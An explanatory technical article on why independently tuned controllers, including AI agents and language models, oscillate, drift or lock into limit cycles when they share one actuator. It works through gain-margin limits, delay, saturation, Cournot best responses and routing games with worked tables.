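# Oscillation and limit cycles when independently trained controllers share one actuator

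## What a shared actuator is and what counts as a limit cycle

A shared actuator is one adjustable quantity that two or more controllers can change, such as a valve's opening, a product's price, a phone network setting or an aircraft's trim. A simple household example is two thermostats controlling one heater. The Fine Homebuilding discussion *two t stats* includes a suggestion to connect two thermostats to an air conditioner in parallel, so that it runs whenever either one calls for cooling.

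Each thermostat is a controller, meaning anything that measures a result and acts to change it. A controller can be a fixed rule, a trained policy (a learned mapping from observations to actions) or an AI agent. It acts to bring the measured quantity to a target value, which engineers call the setpoint. The error is the difference between the target and the measurement.

An ordinary thermostat only switches the heater on or off. If the heater's output can vary, the controller also has to set the size of the correction, and the gain is how large that correction is for a given error. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, show the effect of raising the gain on a process with three lags in series. At gains of 1, 2 and 5, the output settles 50%, 33% and 17% short of its target. A higher gain also makes the output swing more before it settles, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

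Integral action removes the leftover error by applying a correction that keeps growing for as long as any error remains. The controller's output can therefore come to rest only when the error is zero, so a loop with integral action that settles does so on its target. This argument works for almost any process, but it assumes that a resting state exists, and one may not when two controllers share a heater.

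Loop delay is the time from an action until its effect shows in the data the controller acts on. In a heated house, this is the time the radiator takes to warm up and the warm air takes to reach the wall sensor. Until then, the controller keeps correcting an error it has already dealt with. In software, much of the delay can come from reporting. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) ran two software agents on a 5G test network and counted loop delay as the interval between reports plus the time needed to measure, transmit and enforce a change.

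An actuator or a command saturates when it reaches a limit it cannot exceed. A heater at full power gives no more heat however cold the room is, and while it stays there the feedback loop is in effect cut. Integral action makes this worse through an effect engineers call windup. In a cruise-control simulation by Åström and Murray, a car meets a steep hill after 5 seconds and the throttle opens fully. The integral correction keeps building until the speed recovers at 25 seconds. By then it is so large that the throttle stays open, the car overshoots its set speed, and the speed settles only at 40 seconds.

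### How controllers share an actuator

The system may add the commands together. On Airbus aircraft with sidesticks, according to AviationPros' *Fly-by-wire Primer*, two pilots who move their sticks at the same time produce the algebraic sum of both inputs. If one pushes halfway left and the other halfway right, the inputs cancel. The sum can also saturate. According to the documentation of FlyByWire, a flight-simulator project, the flight control laws limit the combined order to the full deflection of one stick. Thermostats in parallel are an on/off version of this, since two calls for heat produce no more heat than one.

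In other systems the latest command replaces the earlier one. BACnet, a communication standard for heating, ventilation and other building equipment, lets any device on a network write to certain settings of any other device. Software Toolbox explains that for settings without a priority scheme, the last write overwrites all previous ones, with no conflict resolution. Some settings with priorities can also behave this way. A Siemens manual describes two software objects that represent the same point in a building. If both command it at the lowest priority, the last command takes effect.

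When each new command overwrites the last, only one is in force at a time, but corrections can still add up if the commands specify changes rather than levels. If each thermostat writes a level ("run at 60%"), the second write replaces the first. If each reads the current level and writes a change ("10% more than now"), the second write builds on the first. Corrections also add up in pricing software that raises or lowers the current price by a step, however the database handles the writes.

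An arbiter is a component that admits, rejects or orders proposed changes before they reach the actuator. BACnet has one for its more important settings. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* describes its 16 priority levels, with manual life-safety commands at the top. The highest occupied level takes precedence, and a default value applies when all the levels are empty. The take-over button on the Airbus sidestick is also an arbiter, but it gives control to the last pilot to press and hold it.

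Fusion research offers two other designs. The DIII-D tokamak, a ring-shaped device that confines hot plasma with magnets, can run several machine-learning controllers at once, and more than one may command the same actuator. In *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) handle conflicting commands by sending neither and alerting the operators. They call this approach naive and suggest that a later version could add the commands together, with one controller supplying a base load of heating power and another a small correction. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (2020) describes a different scheme, in which controllers request actuators for their tasks and a manager solves an optimization problem to allocate them.

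An arbiter alone does not guarantee that the controllers behave well. When the arbiter rejects a controller's command, the effect on that controller is much like actuator saturation, because its output changes nothing while any integral term keeps accumulating. If the arbiter later gives it the actuator, the controller applies the accumulated correction all at once unless the designer has prevented this.

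### Limit cycles and the motions that resemble them

The state x of a system can be drawn as a point. For the heated room, the point's coordinates are the temperature and the heater's output. The point traces a path as time passes, and if the motion repeats after some period T, so that x(t + T) = x(t) for all t, the path is a closed curve. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Limit Cycles* (2011) defines a limit cycle as a closed curve that is isolated, meaning that the paths right next to it are not closed and so must spiral. The limit cycle is stable if these paths spiral towards it from both sides, unstable if they spiral away on both sides, and semi-stable if they spiral towards it on one side and away on the other.

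*Limit cycle*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, adds that the system must be autonomous, meaning that its rules do not depend on time. A heater that works harder every night has a forced oscillation rather than a limit cycle, because the nightly cold drives it.

A small model shows how limit cycles arise. Let x be the number of degrees a room is above its target. At each time step, a tenth of x fades on its own and the controller removes a further gx, where g is its gain, so the next value is 0.9x − gx. Some rows of the table add saturation, which limits the controller's effect to one degree per step.

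| Gain | Saturation | Starting 0.1° off target | Starting 0.5° off target | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | −0.06, 0.04, −0.02, … | −0.30, 0.18, −0.11, … | decaying oscillation |
| 1.9 | none | −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, … | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, … | neutral cycle |
| 2.5 | none | −0.16, 0.26, −0.41, … | −0.80, 1.28, −2.05, … | runaway growth |
| 2.5 | 1° per step | ends at ±0.53 | ends at ±0.53 | stable limit cycle |

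Only the last row is a limit cycle. Each step flips the sign of x without changing its magnitude, so −x = 0.9x − 1, which gives x = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. This amplitude does not depend on the starting point.

Without saturation, no gain would do this. In a linear system, scaling any possible motion gives another possible motion, so every closed curve has neighbours of slightly different size and none is isolated, as IEEE's *limit cycles* page points out. A limit cycle needs something nonlinear, such as a limit, an on/off switch or a minimum step size. In shared control, the usual explanation is that too much gain pushes the system away from rest and saturation stops it going further.

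A decaying oscillation is easy to confuse with a limit cycle in a short record. The test is whether successive peaks shrink, but it can mislead if new disturbances keep arriving, because a loop that settles slowly may then never appear settled. Drift is a slow movement in one direction with no return. It can be invisible, because two controllers may push increasingly hard against each other while the actuator stays still. In runaway growth, swings widen each time or a value climbs without swinging. In practice, this lasts only until the system reaches a limit. Depending on the system, it may then start to cycle or stick there.

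Chaos is harder to recognize by eye. A chaotic system stays within bounds and moves back and forth but never repeats exactly, and two runs that start almost alike soon follow very different paths. Two runs that start near a stable limit cycle settle onto the same loop, though one may be ahead of the other.

The frictionless pendulum is the standard example of a neutral cycle. Its motion repeats exactly, but a slightly harder push makes it swing slightly wider forever. Gelb and Vander Velde (1968), in *Steady-State Oscillations in Nonlinear Systems*, distinguish conservative oscillations like the pendulum's, which can have any of a continuous range of sizes, from limit cycles, whose size does not depend on how the motion began. The Van der Pol oscillator, x″ − μ(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0, was first used to describe electrical circuits and can show either behaviour. When μ is positive, the middle term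 amplifies small swings and damps large ones, which produces one stable limit cycle. LibreTexts' *Limit cycles* sets μ to zero, which removes that term and leaves circles of every size.

The difference matters for repairs because a stable limit cycle returns to its old size after a disturbance. Waiting won't stop it, so somebody has to change the gain, the delay or the limits. A neutral cycle keeps the size the last disturbance gave it, and even slight friction will make it die out. Some learning agents in games with opposed interests follow neutral cycles.

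Unstable limit cycles never appear in a record because the system always leaves them, but they can determine how large a disturbance must be to start a lasting oscillation. Gelb and Vander Velde analyze a loop with a switch that ignores small errors. With some settings, the loop has two limit cycles, and only the larger is stable. A disturbance smaller than the unstable cycle fades, while a larger one leaves the loop oscillating permanently at the stable cycle. Tests that use only disturbances below that size therefore don't reveal the oscillation.

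A limit cycle is not always a fault. Åström and Murray report that many commercial controllers briefly create one on purpose by replacing the normal control law with a simple switch, then use the size and period of the resulting oscillation to choose their gains.

### What independent training leaves out

A controller is independently trained if its makers tuned it against a system in which the other controllers were absent or fixed. "Trained" includes tuning by hand. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang gave their agents simple rules so that a complicated learned policy could not explain the results. Two copies of one model also count as independently trained if neither was present while the other was learning.

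Two controllers tuned separately can lose their gain margin when they share an actuator. In the 1940s, John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols told technicians to raise a controller's gain until the loop began to oscillate and then, for the simplest type of controller, to set half that value. This leaves a gain margin of 2, meaning the gain could double before the loop became unstable. In Åström and Murray's three-lag process the critical gain is 8, so a technician would choose 4. A second technician who tuned another controller on the same process, with the first switched off, would also choose 4. If both controllers are then switched on and their commands add, the total gain is 8 and no margin remains, even though each controller was tuned correctly and passed its own test.

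Training controllers in isolation doesn't establish whether they will work together. In use, each controller acts on the process plus the other controllers' reactions, which is a different system from the one it was tuned on. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) states that in phone networks, where separately developed applications can influence the same settings, the combined behaviour of two control loops depends on how their decisions relate as well as on what each decides. According to *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), unresolved conflicts between such loops appear as oscillation over consecutive decision cycles.

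Rothstein and colleagues describe five applications at DIII-D. Three command the power of the same neutral beams, which heat the plasma, and each had its own experiment. Controllers in this system are not allowed to communicate with one another, so two that have to interact must be implemented as a single controller. This at least requires someone to consider how they interact.

### Oscillation in use and oscillation in learning

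When the policies are finished training, the actuator may oscillate while the policies stay fixed. When they are still learning, the policies themselves may also oscillate, as each adapts to the latest version of the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two cases by what varies. For agents that do not adapt, the actions and the state of the environment vary, while the strategies and the network weights behind them stay fixed. For agents that adapt, the strategies vary too, and the learning algorithm and its settings, such as the learning rate, govern how they change.

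The report by Hammond and colleagues, a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, lists cyclic behaviour among its "destabilising dynamics", next to feedback loops and chaos. Its example is Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. With one agent, it converges on the best policy under modest conditions. With several agents whose interests partly conflict, it can cycle and never converge. Hammond and colleagues add that cycles "need not carry any risk", and a price that wobbles by a cent, for example, harms nobody. They are concerned that a cycle can remove a property that the system's designers were counting on, such as the incentive to bid honestly in an auction.

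An oscillation in use and an oscillation in learning can look alike from outside, because a changing policy usually moves the actuator too. Freezing the policies tells them apart. If the actuator keeps swinging, the cause is gains, delays and limits, and training each agent further on its own is unlikely to cure it. If the swinging stops, the learning was driving it. The time scales also tend to differ, because loop delay largely sets the pace of an oscillation in use, while an oscillation in learning follows the pace of the updates, which may be weeks apart.

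In either form, controllers that work well alone can fail to settle together for three reasons. Their combined corrections may be too strong even though they share a target, as happened to the two technicians. Their targets may differ. A room cannot be at both 20 and 22 degrees, so if both thermostats use integral action, at least one correction never stops growing. Or their objectives may be opposed, so that improving one agent's result worsens the other's. This happened on Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's 5G network, where one agent claimed more radio capacity to keep delays short and the other cut idle capacity, which lengthened the delays again. The swings disappeared when either agent was switched off.

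## How agents with the same target oscillate when their corrections add up

Agents that share a target can still make an actuator oscillate, because each may correct the whole error as if it were the only one acting. Whether they settle depends on how many there are, how strongly each one reacts and how old its data are.

### The limit on combined gain

Suppose N identical programs adjust the number of servers running a website. At every step, each program adds or removes enough servers to correct a fraction k of the error, so k is its gain. The programs see the error as it was d steps ago, and their corrections add up. If x(t) is the number of servers at step t and r is the target, then

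x(t+1) = x(t) − Nk(x(t−d) − r)

N and k appear only as a product, so ten agents with a gain of 0.1 have the same effect as one agent with a gain of 1. The agents add each correction to the current level, so this is a simple form of integral action.

Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, found the exact condition for an equation of this kind to settle, and Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, restate it. In the notation used here, the agents settle if and only if

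0 < Nk < 2 sin(π/(2(2d+1)))

The upper limit follows from a geometric argument. At the limit, the error oscillates without growing or shrinking. This oscillation can be represented by the height of a point that moves round a circle of radius 1, turning through an angle ω at each step. From one step to the next, the point moves along a chord of length 2 sin(ω/2), at an angle of 90° + ω/2 from its current radius. The combined correction has to produce this move. The correction has length Nk, and because it opposes the error of d steps ago, it points at an angle of 180° − dω from that radius. The directions match when ω = 180°/(2d+1), and the lengths then match when Nk = 2 sin(90°/(2d+1)), which is the limit above written in degrees. One full oscillation takes 4d + 2 steps.

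| Delay d | Limit on Nk | Most agents that settle if k = 0.1 | Period of the swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 19 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1.00 | 9 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.62 | 6 | 10 steps |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 14 steps |
| 5 | 0.28 | 2 | 22 steps |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1 | 42 steps |

The first step of delay halves the number of agents the actuator can tolerate, and at a delay of ten steps even two cautious agents are too many. The last column helps diagnose oscillation. If a shared setting swings with a period about two steps longer than four times the known delay, delayed overcorrection is a likely cause.

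Acting more often lowers the limit if the delay in minutes stays the same. If the data are ten minutes old, agents that act every ten minutes have d = 1 and a limit of 1. Agents that act every minute have d = 10 and a limit of 0.15, so each of their corrections has to be nearly seven times smaller.

The formula assumes that every agent has the same delay. *A Note on Asymptotic Stability Conditions for Delay Difference Equations* (Kaewong, Lenbury and Niamsup, 2005) quotes an exact limit for equal gains with evenly spaced delays. For three agents with delays of 1, 2 and 3 steps, each gain must stay below 0.236, which allows a combined gain of 0.71. If all three had a delay of 2 steps, the combined limit would be 0.62. Spreading the delays helps a little here because the three corrections no longer peak at the same time.

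### Two agents settle and three do not

With a delay of one step, the limit on Nk is 1. If each agent has a gain of 0.4, the combined gain is 0.4 for one agent, 0.8 for two and 1.2 for three. The table shows the error after the website has had 10 servers too many for a period. It includes fractions of a server so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. In the last column, no agent may add or remove more than two servers per step.

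| Step | One agent | Two agents | Three agents | Three agents, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −6.0 | −14.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −7.6 | −11.6 | −6.8 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −2.8 | 5.2 | −4.4 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 3.3 | 19.1 | 1.6 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 5.5 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 2.9 | −10.1 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −25.5 | −1.0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −3.8 | −13.4 | −7.0 |
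| 10 | 0.1 | −2.6 | 17.2 | −5.7 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 33.3 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 12.7 | 6.3 |

At step 1, three agents have already brought the error from 10 down to −2, but their data still show 10, so together they remove another 12 servers. By the time the shortage shows up in their data, it has grown to 14 servers, which is more than the original surplus of 10.

With a delay of one step, each step multiplies the size of the swing by √(Nk) once Nk exceeds 0.25. The factors are 0.63 for one agent, 0.89 for two and 1.10 for three. One agent needs about 10 steps to reduce the swing to 1% of its starting size, while two agents need about 41. A team that added the second agent would see the system still settle, but more slowly, and might not realize that a third would make the swing grow.

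### How a limit on each move produces a limit cycle

Without a cap, the three-agent swing grows without end. With the cap, it approaches a repeating pattern of 6, 6, 0, −6, −6, 0. This pattern is a stable limit cycle, because it also appears, after about 50 steps, when the website starts with an error of only 0.1.

Each of the three agents can move at most two servers per step, so together they can move six. When the delayed reading is 6 or −6, their combined correction would be 7.2 servers, but the cap limits it to 6. Starting from an error of 6, the first correction brings the error to 0. The next reading still shows 6, so the agents make the same correction again and the error falls to −6. One step later the reading shows 0 and no agent moves, and then the error starts back toward 6.

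The cap sets the size of the swing but doesn't remove it. Halving the cap to one server per agent gives a cycle between 3 and −3. Adding a fourth agent with its own allowance of two servers gives a cycle between 8 and −8. Tightening the cap until the swing looked acceptable would leave the combined gain at 1.2, where any disturbance starts the cycle again.

Engineers predict such cycles with the describing function, an approximate method that Nikolay Krylov and Nikolay Bogoliubov developed in the 1930s. They assume that the swing is a pure sine wave and calculate the effective gain, which is how strongly the capped controllers respond to that wave on average. The effective gain is the full 1.2 for small waves, because the corrections never reach the cap, and it falls for larger waves, because the cap cuts off the tops of the corrections. The predicted limit cycle is the wave for which the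 effective gain is exactly 1, so that the swing neither grows nor shrinks.

The method also explains why the cycle is stable. If the swing grows, the cap limits the corrections more, so the effective gain falls below 1 and the swing shrinks back, while a smaller swing raises the effective gain above 1 and grows again. In the server example, the describing function predicts peaks of 5.98, against 6 in the simulation. The prediction is close because the actual cycle resembles a sampled sine wave. When the motion is far from a sine wave, the method can miss a cycle or predict one that doesn't exist.

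### What gain margin each controller needs

Someone who installs a controller rarely knows k and d for every other controller, but may know the new controller's gain margin from a test. Identical agents avoid sustained oscillation if each one's gain margin is greater than the number of agents. For example, an agent with a gain of 0.4 and a limit of 1 has a gain margin of 2.5, so two such agents can share the actuator but three cannot.

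Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad derive the general rule for two loops in *Split parallel control*. They study an arrangement common in chemical plants, where two controllers measure the same quantity but have different targets and move different inputs. In their household example, cheap hot-water heating is set to 23 degrees and expensive electric heating to 22. On a mild day only the hot water runs. On a cold day it reaches full power, the temperature falls and the electric heating takes over. These are strictly two actuators, but when both inputs affect the process in the same way, the arithmetic is the same as for two commands added on one actuator, except that each input has its own limits.

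The derivation starts from the frequency at which a loop's response lags by half a cycle, so that a correction reinforces the swing it should oppose. A loop is stable if it returns less than the whole swing at that frequency, and the gain margin is one divided by the fraction it returns. A loop with a gain margin of 4, for example, returns a quarter. If two loops have the same dynamics, they reach half a cycle of lag at the same frequency and the fractions add. Writing GM1 and GM2 for the two gain margins, the pair is stable if and only if

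1/GM1 + 1/GM2 < 1

Two identical loops therefore each need a gain margin above 2. More generally, for N loops with the same dynamics, the sum of 1/GM over all of them must stay below 1, so N identical loops each need a gain margin above N. The margin of 2 that the two technicians left is already too small for two loops, and five identical loops would each need a margin above 5.

The sum-of-reciprocals rule assumes equal dynamics, so it can be wrong when controllers differ. It is slightly too strict for the three server agents with delays of 1, 2 and 3 steps, limiting each gain to 0.206 when the true limit is 0.236. It can also be too lenient, because a weak second loop that pushes at the wrong moment can destabilize a loop whose swings die out very slowly, even if that loop has an unlimited gain margin. When controllers differ in speed, the rule is a first check, and only a test with all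 of them running can confirm the result.

Forsman and colleagues also simulated a pair of loops that breaks the rule. The two loops were identical, each with a gain margin of only 1.31, so the reciprocals added up to 1.53. The process had a five-minute lag and a two-minute delay. The controllers' settings cancelled the lag, which left an integral correction acting two minutes late, the continuous counterpart of the server equation. Both gains would have had to be about a third lower to satisfy the rule.

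The swings died out with targets of 50 and 52 and with targets of 50 and 51.95, but they settled into a limit cycle with targets of 50 and 51. When the targets differ enough, the controllers push against each other until one reaches its limit (see the next section). That controller then stops responding, and the other is stable by itself. When the targets are close, a swing easily carries the measurement past both of them, so both controllers push in the same direction and their combined gain is too high again.

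This makes the outcome hard to predict once the margins are too small. Forsman and colleagues report that it depends on the starting state, the size of the disturbance and the distance between the targets, and they have no general theory of when the swings die out. They doubt the problem is serious in practice if each controller has a gain margin of at least 2, and preferably more. That advice is sound for the two controllers they consider, but adding a third requires a larger margin.

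### Language models that adjust one total

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, ran an experiment that comes close to measuring Nk directly. Each player in a group privately chooses a number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to equal a hidden target between 51 and 100. After each round, all players learn how far the sum was above or below the target. They cannot communicate and have 15 rounds to hit the target. The researchers gave language models the same targets and group sizes that human players had faced in an earlier study.

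The group's combined gain is the change in the sum per unit of error. A gain of 1 would hit the target in the next round. Because the players react to the latest result, the swings grow if the gain is above 2. Human groups averaged 0.77, so they tended to correct too little and approach the target from one side. Groups of language models averaged 1.39, which should produce swings around the target that shrink by about 60% each round.

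When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step, larger groups had a higher combined gain and failed more often, as expected. The combined gain was 0.99 in groups of 2–3 players, 1.27 in groups of 4–7 and 1.69 in groups of 10–17, and the groups failed to solve 2%, 20% and 70% of the games, respectively. The gain rose much more slowly than the number of players, so each player evidently reacted less in larger groups, but not by enough to offset the added players.

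Some groups had measured gains just below 2, such as 1.88 for Llama 3.3 and 1.92 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in medium-sized groups. One of these groups failed every game and the other failed 88%, although gains below 2 should have let them settle slowly. The way gain is measured probably explains the discrepancy. If a group alternates steadily between two sums, the change per unit of error is exactly 2, whatever the players' underlying gain. Players with a much higher underlying gain soon reach the limits of 0 and 50, which stop their swings from growing and leave them alternating. A group in a limit cycle would therefore have a measured gain near 2.

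Two players are enough to produce this failure. If the sum is 1 too low and both add 1, it becomes 1 too high, and if both then subtract 1, it is too low again. Many small groups of models failed by about this much. DeepSeek-V3 without step-by-step reasoning missed by 1.2 on average in the small-group games it failed. Different training did not make the models' reactions complement each other. Groups that mixed different companies' models failed 86% of these games and missed by about 1.5, while groups made up of copies of one of those models failed 30% to 59% under the plain prompt.

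Gain does not explain every failure. In large groups, DeepSeek-V3 without step-by-step reasoning had a combined gain of only 0.52 and still failed 95% of its games. If 17 players all move by one in the same direction, the sum changes by 17, so hitting a single number is difficult even for cautious players. Human groups partly avoided this problem because some players kept the same number for a whole game (4% in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large groups), so fewer players made corrections. No language model did this, although training one to keep its number more often helped up to a point.

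*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a harder version. Players learn only whether the sum was too high or too low and don't know how many others are playing, so they can't match their correction to the error or divide it by the size of the group. In 7,150 games with GPT-4.1, each additional player lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about half. Identical strategies cause oscillation in this game, so the randomness may have helped by keeping the players from all making the same correction at once.

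These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may react less strongly. The limit of 2 would still apply to them.

### Firms that choose how much to produce

The same arithmetic appears in Cournot competition, an economic model in which several firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, so each firm's choice affects the price they all receive. A firm's best response is the output that earns it the most, given what the others produce. At a Nash equilibrium, every firm is making its best response, so none gains by changing its output alone.

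Suppose the price is A minus total output and every firm has a cost of c per unit. Each firm's best response is then half of what remains after subtracting c and the other firms' output from A. If all n firms produce e units more than at equilibrium, each firm's rivals together produce (n−1)e units too many, so the firm cuts its own output to (n−1)e/2 below equilibrium. Each round of simultaneous best responses therefore multiplies the deviation by −(n−1)/2, which is −0.5 for two firms, −1 for three and −1.5 for four.

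When firms in a Cournot game use best-response strategies, two firms converge, three oscillate forever and four or more diverge. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Tord Palander and Reghinos Theocharis found this independently. In the terms of the server equation, the firms correct total output with a combined gain of (n+1)/2, which reaches the no-delay limit of 2 at three firms. Their corrections add up because each firm reacts to the same total, even though the firms are rivals with no agreed target.

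Output cannot fall below zero, and this limit has the same effect as the cap on servers. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this limit, simultaneous best responses always end either at an equilibrium or in a two-round cycle. Their example has four firms, A = 20 and no costs. At equilibrium each firm makes 4 units. If each starts at 5, its next outputs are 2.5, 6.25, 0.63 and 9.06, and from then on all four alternate between 0 and 10 because each firm responds to what the others produced in the previous round.

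The swing is a neutral cycle with three firms, because its size depends on where they started, and a limit cycle with four. In both cases there is an equilibrium that would satisfy every firm, but the firms miss it because they all adjust at once and each makes its full correction. Liu and colleagues note that the firms do reach it if they take turns.

Moving only part of the way also works. Franklin Fisher drew attention to the speed of adjustment in this model, and the exact condition is easy to derive. If each firm moves a fraction λ of the way from its current output to its best response, the combined gain becomes λ(n+1)/2. This stays below 2 if

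λ < 4/(n+1)

Four firms can each move just under 80% of the way, and ten firms just under 36%. A firm that doesn't know how many competitors it has can't calculate this fraction, and neither can an agent that doesn't know how many others use its actuator.

### Travellers who learn which route to take

The Cournot firms in this model don't learn, since each calculates its best response. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a large population that learns from experience how to divide itself between two routes. Each route takes longer as more people use it. At equilibrium, a fraction b takes the first route, both routes take the same time, and the total travel time is as low as possible.

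Each traveller has a probability of taking each route and updates it using a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights update. After every trip, the rule multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's cost, then rescales the two so they add up to 1. A larger learning rate ε makes each trip change the probabilities more.

Let x be the fraction on the first route, N the total demand and L = ln(x/(1−x)) the logarithm of the odds of taking that route. With the costs scaled so that their two slopes add up to 1, the learning rule becomes

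L(t+1) = L(t) − a(x(t) − b), where a = N ln(1/(1−ε))

This is the server equation without delay, except that the correction applies to L while the error is in x. Close to equilibrium, a small change in L changes x by b(1−b) times as much. Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ab(1−b), and the population settles only if

ab(1−b) < 2

If the two routes are equally good, b = 0.5 and a has to stay below 8. With a learning rate of 0.01, ln(1/(1−ε)) is about 0.01005, so the system is stable only up to a demand of about 796. Above that, each traveller still follows the same rule, but too many of them make the same small correction at once.

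Above the limit, the population alternates between the routes. At a demand of about 995, a quarter above the limit, the fraction on the first route swings between 14.5% and 85.5%. At twice the limiting demand, nearly everyone would take one route one day and the other the next. If b is not 0.5, raising the demand eventually leads to chaos.

Long-run averages don't show whether the system is calm, cycling or chaotic, because the average flow on each route equals the equilibrium flow in all three cases. Over many steps, the equation for L adds up to a total change of −a times the sum of the errors. Chotibut and colleagues show that x stays away from 0 and 1 in the long run, so L stays bounded. The sum of the errors therefore stays bounded too, and the average error shrinks to zero over time. The same reasoning applies to the uncapped server equation whenever its swings don't grow.

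Costs don't average out in this way. A crowded route is expensive and also has more people on it to pay the expense, so total cost depends on the square of the flow. Chotibut and colleagues find that the average cost, divided by the best possible cost, is

1 + variance of x/(b(1−b))

In the example with a demand of 995, the fraction is always 0.355 away from 0.5, so the variance is 0.126 and the cost is 50% above the optimum. As demand grows, this excess approaches 100%. A traffic authority that looked only at weekly average flows would see an even split between the routes and miss the excess cost. It could detect the problem by measuring the variance of the flow.

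Halving the learning rate ε roughly doubles the demand the system can carry, but for any fixed rate, however small, some level of demand is too high. The result also extends to more than two routes and to travellers who differ from one another.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) suggests that seeing more of what others do can strengthen such shared reactions. Ten copies of a small language model repeatedly chose whether to visit a venue that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. By default, each agent saw its own history and a summary of the previous round. The researchers then added links that each let one agent see another's past choices, varying the number from zero to all 90 possible links. The group's total payoff tended to fall as the number of links rose, because the agents increasingly stayed away together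 and came back together.

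## Different targets: drift, standoff and alternating commands

When two agents have different targets, whether the actuator oscillates depends on how the system handles their commands. If the system adds the commands together, the actuator can come to rest between the targets while the opposing commands keep growing. If each command replaces the one before, the actuator switches back and forth.

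### Why commands that add produce a standoff

Suppose agent A contributes x to a lever and agent B contributes y, so the lever's position is s = x + y. A's target is a and B's target is b. A's cost is half its squared error, ½(s − a)², and B's is ½(s − b)². Each agent follows the gradient of its cost, meaning that it changes its own contribution in the direction that lowers the cost, at a rate equal to the slope:

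dx/dt = a − s

dy/dt = b − s

Each contribution keeps changing for as long as its agent has an error, so both agents use integral action. Adding the two equations gives the motion of the lever, and subtracting them gives the motion of the gap between the contributions:

ds/dt = a + b − 2s

d(x − y)/dt = a − b

The lever therefore settles at (a + b)/2, while x − y keeps growing at a constant rate. With targets of 22 and 20, the lever settles at 21. A is then 1 below its target and keeps raising x, while B is 1 above its target and keeps lowering y. If both start with a contribution of 10.5, after 100 units of time A contributes 110.5 and B contributes −89.5, and the lever is still at 21.

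The drift shows up only in the agents' own logs, where each has a constant error and a command that never stops changing.

If A has gain k₁ and B has gain k₂, the lever settles at the weighted average (k₁a + k₂b)/(k₁ + k₂). If A had three times B's gain, the lever would settle at 21.5. Raising an agent's gain therefore moves the lever towards that agent's target, which gives the other agent's owner a reason to raise its gain too. Both increases raise the combined gain, and harmless drift can turn into oscillation if the total exceeds what the actuator can tolerate.

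### What an effort cost changes

The drift has no end because pushing is free. Suppose each agent also pays for its effort, so that A's cost becomes ½(s − a)² + ½ρx² and B's becomes ½(s − b)² + ½ρy². The equations are now

dx/dt = a − s − ρx

dy/dt = b − s − ρy

The gap stops growing when ρ(x − y) equals a − b, so its final size is (a − b)/ρ. The lever settles at (a + b)/(2 + ρ). For a = 22, b = 20 and ρ = 0.01, the gap is 2/0.01 = 200 and the lever is at 20.9.

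| Effort cost ρ | Lever settles at | A contributes | B contributes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | grows without end | falls without end | grows without end |
| 0.01 | 20.9 | 110.4 | −89.6 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2 |

When the penalty on effort is low, the standoff is a hundred times larger than the difference between the agents' targets. A high penalty removes most of the standoff but makes both agents stop well short of their targets.

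The standoff also develops much more slowly than the lever settles. With ρ = 0.01, the lever covers most of the distance to its resting place in about half a unit of time, while the gap needs about 100 units to reach most of its final size. A test that lasted ten units would end with the lever settled and the gap at less than a tenth of its final size.

If the two commands are only numbers that software adds up, a standoff of 110 against −90 may waste nothing. If they drive a heater and a cooler, it wastes energy continuously. In both cases, switching off one agent is dangerous. If B's contribution suddenly drops to zero, the lever jumps from 20.9 to 110.4 before A can react.

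### Why disagreement alone doesn't cause oscillation

A linear system oscillates when it has a complex pair of eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is real, some fixed combination of the variables grows or shrinks at that rate without oscillating. In the equations with an effort cost, x + y has the eigenvalue −(2 + ρ) and x − y has the eigenvalue −ρ. Both are real and negative, so deviations in both combinations fade. Without an effort cost, the eigenvalue for x − y is zero, so nothing stops the drift.

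The eigenvalues are real because the agents affect each other in the same direction. A rise in x makes B lower y, and a rise in y makes A lower x. The eigenvalues stay real even if the agents have different positive gains. They don't depend on the targets, so a larger disagreement produces a larger standoff but no rotation.

To get oscillation, the system needs some further ingredient, such as one of these:

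- **Large steps or delay.** If both agents act at once and each changes its contribution by k times its error, the limits from the previous section apply whatever the targets are. The swings grow if k is above 1, or above 0.5 with data one step old.
- **Lag.** If the measured quantity follows the lever through a single lag, such as the slow warming of a room, the lever may swing but always settles. With two equal lags of length τ in series, the swings grow once the combined gain exceeds 2/τ.
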